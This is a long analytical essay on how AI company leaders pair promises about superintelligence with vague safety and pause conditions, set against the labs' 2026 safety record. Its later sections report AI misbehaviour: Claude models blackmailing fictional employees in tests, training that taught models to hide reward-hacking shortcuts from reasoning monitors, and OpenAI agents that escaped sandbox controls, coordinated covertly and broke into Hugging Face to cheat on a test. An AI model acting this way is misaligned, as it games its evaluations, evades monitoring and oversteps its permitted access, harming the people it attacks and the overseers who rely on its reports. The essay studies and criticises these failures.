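An essay can also gain credibility from a safety policy it never describes, even though a company can have an excellent testing policy and no solution to the problem it is testing for. A reader who knows that a company has a long safety framework, and then reads its leader's promise that superintelligence will cure every disease, may reasonably assume that the framework explains how to control a superintelligence. But Google DeepMind's researchers left the new risks of superintelligence for later work, and OpenAI has called alignment a hard research problem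 that still needs solving.

Putting promises and risks in one document does not by itself ensure that readers notice both. Anthropic's filing mentions both cures and the possible end of humanity, but the risk factors start on page 26, and Mowshowitz thinks nobody will read most of the text in filings like this. Readers are more likely to notice a condition if it is near the promise.

Separate documents therefore make sense for the details of safety but not for the condition itself. Meta's framework states the condition for personal superintelligence in 14 words, so a lack of space can't explain why a 6,500-word essay leaves it out. A leader could write, "These cures depend on our keeping control of the AI, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and our safety policy explains what we test for." That sentence would take a few seconds to read and would direct readers to the details.

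### What evidence about readers would decide

This conclusion assumes that few people who read an essay go on to read the company's safety policy. Companies could check that assumption. Ars Technica put the readership of "The Gentle Singularity" at nearly 600,000. If the post had linked to the Preparedness Framework and 1% of readers had followed the link, about 6,000 people would have opened it. That might be enough if they included the legislators and journalists who inform everyone else.

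An experiment would be more useful than counting clicks, which would not show what readers understood. Researchers could randomly assign readers one of three versions of the same essay: one that doesn't mention safety, one that only links to the company's safety framework, and one that states the safety condition alongside the promised benefits. A week later, they could ask all the readers what has to go right before the benefits arrive. If readers who got the link did as well as those who read the condition in the essay, leaders could safely leave the subject to other documents. If they did no better than readers whose version didn't mention safety, the link would mainly protect the company's reputation.

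Researchers could also collect news reports that quote each essay's promise and count how many include its safety condition. Many people know these essays only through such reports, so they would not see a link at the bottom of the original.

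## What should happen if safety falls behind

Readers learn little from a safety condition unless they also know how anyone would notice that it wasn't being met and what would happen then. For example, "We'll call off the match if the weather is dangerous" gives only the consequence, while "The referee will call off the match if lightning strikes within ten kilometres" also includes a test and identifies who decides. In their latest texts, the AI leaders describe consequences better than they describe tests.

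### OpenAI's reasons to stop

In OpenAI's April 2026 principles, Altman expects that the company will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers until they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems before going further. Waiting is a real consequence, but he gives no measure of "sufficiently" and doesn't say who would decide, so OpenAI could continue whenever it thought a problem was solved well enough.

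In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development "when needed", because companies and countries find it hard to escape the incentives to compete. They don't say how to tell when a slowdown is needed, or what OpenAI should do until such an organisation exists.

A month later OpenAI did pause its model training for a time. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also told reporters that he had discussed with the White House the "need" to slow development. The pause shows that OpenAI can act alone, but it followed an accident rather than a failed test that the company had set in advance.

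Pachocki went further in September, writing that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and he fears that nobody is prepared for the consequences. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

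This is the closest anyone at OpenAI comes to saying that the safety condition is about to fail, but "as needed" and "much longer" are too vague for readers to check.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noticed a tension in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki's best argument for quickly training smarter models is that people need them for defence, yet he also wants labs to slow down. He proposes doing both, by using automated research for alignment and slowing down when confidence in safety lags. That could work if OpenAI had a test for when to switch from one to the other. In another post published the same day, OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

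### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

In a joint interview at Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI might be better than people at everything in one or two years, while Hassabis thought it might take five to ten. Both said they would prefer the longer timeline, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace would help society prepare, but said slowing down would require coordination.

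Amodei asked aloud why he couldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline, and Minton Beddoes said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei replied that rival countries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He argued that if America stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

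Even without China, a deal between the two men wouldn't bind OpenAI or Meta. At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI takes longer. Hassabis agreed that this would be better for the world, and she replied that "you guys could do something about that" before closing the session.

Six months later Hassabis proposed his standards body, which could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs "if deemed necessary". Presumably the body would decide whether a slowdown was necessary, and it would have plenty of test results. Hassabis uses benchmark scores to decide which models the body reviews, but he names no result that would make it call for a slowdown.

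### Amodei's move towards slowing down

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that they expect the company would slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They say a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they don't specify any of these themselves. They first want to develop ways to verify that everyone has stopped. They say this is harder than counting missiles because a training run is much easier to hide than a silo, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

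By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. He warned that large groups of rogue agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. On November 30 he published a second part, disclosing that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

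Amodei also announced that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. This begins to address a gap in his June proposal concerning companies' internal use of their models.

Outsiders could check a 14-day wait more easily than a promise to slow down "as needed", especially since Anthropic has given outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Two weeks gives researchers a chance to find a fault but doesn't itself establish safety, so the policy would be stronger if Amodei also said which faults would extend the wait.

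He still calls a pause or halt to AI progress "infeasible and undesirable", but he doesn't seem to rule out shorter stops. He wants the US government to be able to halt advanced development temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In June he had asked only for a power to block or reverse a model's release.

### Zuckerberg on a month's delay

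In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg writes that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could significantly endanger American leadership. He considers even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" because rivals copy innovations within months, and Hassabis's 30-day review could use up half of that lead.

His objection to delay depends on how close the race is. If American labs extend their lead beyond a few months, he writes, taking more time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions".

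Much of that objection also concerns releases rather than training. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous thing labs can do is train powerful models and keep them for themselves. During a month-long review before release, a lab has a powerful model that only it can use. Anthropic's delay did not create that situation, because it came before the main training began, when the company had no stronger model to keep.

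Zuckerberg says that if labs see "any indication of harmful behavior" in AI that improves itself, they should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". Taken literally, "any indication" is a very low threshold, which a single attempt to deceive a researcher would meet. But the labs would judge their own systems, and "adjust" could mean anything from rewriting an instruction to shutting the system down. Meta's board will approve the company's safety criteria for releases, but a self-improving system could cause harm before anyone proposed to release it.

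### Pause terms in the companies' frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, met both tests more fully than any of these essays. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. As GovAI explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

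Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, a month after Davos. One executive told TIME that "unilateral commitments" made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

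The current version, 3.4, promises a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

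Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The first situation may also be rare, since Amodei says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The six-week delay suggests that this commitment has some effect, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has considered a pause strongly enough.

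Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" is still the most exact trigger in any of these texts. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The definition also covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automating research. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain, then doubling the pace would mean two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold.

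Anthropic narrowed the second part in July. A model does not qualify if it speeds up research a great deal but other obstacles slow research by the same amount, leaving the overall pace steady. The company reasons that this steady pace is likely to continue. A sceptic could reply that the pace might jump as soon as one of those obstacles disappeared.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its scaling policy, decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

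OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with a "high" level of dangerous ability, and also during development for a model at the top level, "critical." GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated critical for cybersecurity. Kahn reports that early evidence of its abilities led OpenAI to tighten internal security, but the company still began releasing the model in September.

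| Date | Company | Change to its framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for help with state weapons programmes and divided the one for automated AI research into two | Tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Extended safety reviews from public launches to some large-scale internal uses | Tighter |
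| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the pledge to pause regardless of competitors | Looser |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Made clear that it may still pause whenever it thinks it should | No new duty |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed the trigger for automated AI research | Looser |

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise in its written policy to stop on its own, but by November Amodei was calling in his essays for legal speed limits on all companies. These positions are consistent if he thinks only rules that bind every company can work, but until such rules exist, the public has a weaker promise than it had in 2025.

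### Whether delay or haste is worse

Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree about what people should fear most, but they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both want America to stay ahead of China and support controls on chip exports. Both also think that a few weeks matter. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and Zuckerberg highly values a two-month lead.

The choice can be written as an inequality. Let a be how much a delay reduces the chance of losing control of AI, and b how much it increases the chance that a hostile country takes the lead. Let C and R be how bad those two outcomes would be. The delay is worthwhile, on these two risks alone, if:

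a × C > b × R

Suppose a delay reduces the chance of losing control by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing the lead by five (both numbers are invented). The delay then makes sense only if losing control would be more than five times as bad as losing the lead. That is easy to accept for someone who thinks losing control could end humanity, but not for someone who thinks the labs would notice the problem and fix it.

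Zuckerberg writes that falling behind technologically would "almost certainly" be a bigger national security problem than any specific issue in AI development. But in the same essay he says that AI could at worst put humanity "in peril" if people lost control of it. Losing a technological lead seems unlikely to be worse than that, so his argument holds only if the chance of losing control is very small or a delay would do little to reduce it. He supports neither claim with evidence about how well developers can control their systems.

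The leaders also disagree about whether one company can act alone, partly because a delay can serve two purposes. A company can use the time to fix its own model, which helps even if nobody else slows down. Anthropic's six weeks were mainly for this. A delay can also give governments and the rest of society time to prepare, but competitors can undo that benefit by continuing to advance. Favaro and Clark write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which company was in front.

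Hassabis's prisoners' dilemma applies much more strongly to a long pause than to a short one to fix a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed training for a time in 2026, so a company can sometimes delay alone despite competition. But a six-week delay is weak evidence about whether a company could survive stopping for a year.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from coordinating a pause. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement to hold back AI models could look very similar. A government-ordered slowdown would probably be legally safer than one the companies arranged privately, which is another reason for the federal oversight in Hassabis's original proposal.

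### One vague clause written out in full

Altman's phrase about having "sufficiently solved" serious problems before "proceeding further" could become a full safety condition. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, so the example below uses monitoring as its test.

> *The wording and numbers here are invented for illustration and are not OpenAI's.* Before OpenAI trains a model with more than twice the computing power of its last one, an outside auditor will hide 300 harmful actions in records of the current model's work. If OpenAI's monitors miss any of them, OpenAI will not begin the larger training run until the monitors catch all 300 in a new set that the auditor has kept secret. The auditor will publish every result within 14 days.

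The auditor judges the results. A missed action triggers the delay, which lasts until there is a clean result. The number 300 was chosen because monitors that missed one harmful action in every hundred, with each miss independent, would have only about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300 (0.99^300). A clean result would therefore be good evidence that the monitors miss fewer than one in a hundred.

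Critics could say that 300 is too few, that doubling the computing power is too large a step, or that OpenAI shouldn't choose its own auditor. "Sufficiently solved" is too vague to dispute in this way. A more serious weakness of the test is that the auditor can only hide kinds of harm that somebody has thought of, and a real model might conceal its actions better than the auditor did. A competitor could also move ahead while OpenAI waited, unless the law made every leading lab pass the same test, as Pachocki proposes for safety standards in general.

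## What the essays take as handled, against the 2026 record

When a leader writes as if a problem has been handled, he gives readers no reason to ask for a test. The table lists five things the promises depend on and shows how each leader treats them. "Open" means he presents the problem as unsolved, "assumed openly" means he states his assumption, "assumed silently" means he leaves it unstated, and "replaced" means he relies on a substitute.

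| What the promises need | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems | Assumed openly in 2024, open in 2026 | Assumed silently in 2024, mostly open from June 2025 | Open | Replaced by wide use, as proof that agents serve their users |
| Control of self-improving AI | Assumed silently in both long essays, open in June 2026 | Assumed silently in 2025, open in 2026 | Open | Replaced by a limit on such systems' share of intelligence |
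| Defence against misuse | Assumed openly in 2024, open in 2026 | Mostly assumed silently until 2026, then open | Open | Replaced by agents that defend everyone, but open for biology |
| Coordination between companies and states | Replaced in 2024 by a lead for democracies, open in 2026 | Mostly assumed silently until 2026, then open | Open, and not being met | Replaced by competition |
| Fair distribution | Open | Open | Open | Open for access to AI, assumed silently for how good each person's AI is |

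Some of these entries are debatable. Altman mentioned "good governance" in June 2025, but only in brackets, so he hardly presented coordination as an unsolved problem. Zuckerberg relies on competition, yet his limit on self-improving AI would work only if the leading labs cooperated.

Unstated assumptions about alignment appear only in texts from 2024 and 2025, so it would be unfair to say that any of the four leaders treats alignment as solved, in the usual sense of the word, in his latest essay. They may still make the solution sound closer than it is. The labs' own 2026 publications provide a good check for the first two rows.

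### Training Claude to behave in new situations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude had blackmailed fictional employees in the experiment Amodei described, and tried to fix the behavior. They concluded that because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet, probably including science fiction about dangerous machines, when it had to act by itself using software tools. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

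The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then tempted each copy to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and averaged the results. The sizes are in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads.

| Extra training | Size | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations very like those in the test | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
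| The same, but the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about the same as the row above |

Giving reasons helped much more than showing the right choice alone. The advice examples were the most surprising, because the AI in them faces no temptation and uses no tools. They worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, using a twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on them also did best in a separate, broader audit.

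Kutasov and colleagues found that simply training a model to behave well in near-copies of the test improved its score but not its results in the wider audits. The test then no longer reveals the problem, though most of it remains. Anthropic had used this kind of training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never committed blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

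In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related test, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training with rewards. These results support Amodei's hope that a constitution can shape Claude's character.

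The researchers do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic, and they write that aligning superintelligent AI "is still an unsolved problem".

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that only some kinds of training carry over. But the promises about science depend heavily on training that carries over, because an AI that makes a century of discoveries in a decade will constantly meet situations its training didn't include.

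Lindsey also reports that the interpretability team has changed its priorities, which affects one of Amodei's hopes. The team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to fully understand how AI models work. It now gives more attention to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour by current models. The newer research could still help Anthropic reach its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, because people can detect a fault without understanding the whole system.

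### Cheating that a model stops mentioning

The team feels urgency partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable, which also worries Pachocki, Shah and Dragan. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

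Google's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a company can cause this problem by accident. It reports that in one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

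Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's longer safety report. During training, the model's use of words about cheating fell by 61 per cent, while features typical of cheating became 26 per cent more common in its answers. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

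Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26 per cent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves:

- Unmentioned shortcuts at the start: 1,000 × 0.112 = 112
- Unmentioned shortcuts at the end: 1,260 × 0.364 ≈ 459

Unmentioned cheating would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who only searched the reasoning for words about cheating would have seen what looked like a large improvement. Google cites this as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

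Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that these accidents make it harder to know how well aligned current models are, because people may miss bad behaviour, or see it and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Redwood adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on written reasoning in its own safety case, so the mistakes may not be typical of its safety work.

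### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. Without being told to, the AI agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. They found ways to communicate without permission and shared the work among themselves. Most already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days.

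Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task and carried on, while others refused to take part. One wrote that the others' behaviour was "clearly unethical". Training had evidently given the models some sense of the limits, but not a reliable one.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security investigation on July 5, made some repairs and resumed testing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI realised four days later that its agents were responsible.

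OpenAI already had better protection but had not applied the safeguards from its public products to the test. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during this test. The company's current system for monitoring written reasoning would also have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These findings are more encouraging about the safeguards than about the company's use of them.

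The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so the pre-release reviews that Hassabis and Amodei propose would not necessarily have covered it. Zuckerberg's evidence from billions of satisfied users would not exist for the prototype, because it had no customers. All three approaches depend on a company being able to safely test a model before anyone else uses it, a condition missing from the table above.

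### OpenAI's response and Altman's remark

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on July 21, that the main lesson was that safety and security "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". In an interview published by the *Relentless* podcast on July 25, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that he had waited for this all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) also quotes him calling some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying".

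In these remarks Altman presents the good outcome as a forecast, without stating a condition. His company had stated the condition four days earlier, but in a security notice that few of his listeners would have seen. Judging his whole position by a few spoken sentences would be harsh, especially since in June he had called alignment a hard research problem.

Some experts rejected Altman's claim about the singularity. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said the agents had been pursuing a task set by people and OpenAI could still shut them down. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that calling an agent "rogue" blames the technology and excuses what they consider a gross security failure at OpenAI.

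Riemer and Peter are right that OpenAI's security failed, but its training did too. OpenAI found that the training had rewarded increasingly complex forms of cheating, which may have made the prototype more likely to cheat in the test. Better security might have contained the agents without fixing the training.

OpenAI's longer account in August was much more sombre than Altman's interview. OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot", says it "should never have occurred" and warns that models are reaching a level that could allow "real loss of control". The company deactivated the prototype, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. By then it also required monitoring of written reasoning when training or testing its more capable models with tools.

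One new rule is more exact than anything in the leaders' essays. When the most severe kind of alert goes off, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

### AI that helps to build AI

There is less evidence about the second row of the table, because full recursive self-improvement has not happened. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI is automating parts of it. People are still involved, so they have a chance to catch mistakes before the next model inherits them.

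The year's failures suggest how control could become harder. Developers sometimes use one model's written reasoning to start training the next. Redwood Research warns that if the first model has learned to disguise its reasoning, the next could partly inherit the habit. This is a specific example of a danger that Anthropic's share filing described in general terms.

During the July incident, OpenAI's agents also gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters, a group of linked computers. An automated AI researcher would need legitimate access to such computers. If it were willing to break rules to finish a task, it could interfere with the experiments testing whether its successor was safe.

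AI can also help with this problem. The Claude agents that outperformed 28 human researchers found ways to reduce all ten alignment failures they worked on. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained. That matters because any method for controlling self-improving AI has to keep working as the models grow. But a model 4.7 times larger is still a modest step compared with a superintelligence, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

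### Two readings of the year

An optimist could say the labs are getting better at alignment and are honest about their failures. Kutasov and colleagues found training that also works in situations it doesn't cover. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

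The companies also published a lot of embarrassing information. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood, investigate the July incident and publish their own report. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and found the four break-ins it later listed in its share filing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, a frequent critic of the company, was grateful that Anthropic's August report revealed alarming details it could have kept to itself.

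A pessimist could use much of the same evidence to argue that the promises go beyond what the research supports. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that its first search missed one of the four cases. That incident happened in January, the month Amodei published his essay on risks, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, which makes its behaviour easier to excuse. Even so, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both poor security and alignment problems, including Claude's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

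Cheng points out that Anthropic's public safety roadmap, which is supposed to set out some of its highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment. The company publishes a great deal of alignment research, but without a public goal, outsiders have little to measure its progress against.

The optimist is mostly right about known faults in current models, and the pessimist about the systems that the leaders promise. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who also worked on the study by Kutasov and colleagues, held both views before these incidents. In November 2025 he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones.

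Some of the promises are therefore more doubtful than others. People can benefit from an AI they don't fully trust if they can check its proposals for new drugs in ordinary laboratories. A superintelligence that runs the laboratories itself, or designs its own successor, would need more trust than the 2026 research supports. Openness about failures helps people judge the risk, but it doesn't make the systems safe, and AI companies can publish only the failures they find.

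Some abilities the leaders predicted have arrived. Altman's forecast of systems that produce novel insights came true by the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models were finding previously unknown software flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together for days, much like the copies in Amodei's "country of geniuses".

Predictions about safety, such as Amodei's hope that Claude would "almost never" go against the spirit of its constitution, are harder to check. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of Claude's activity and found only the four serious break-ins, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. That is about one for every 120 million records. The rate is low, but Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of those records, and the search didn't count every way in which it might have gone against its constitution.
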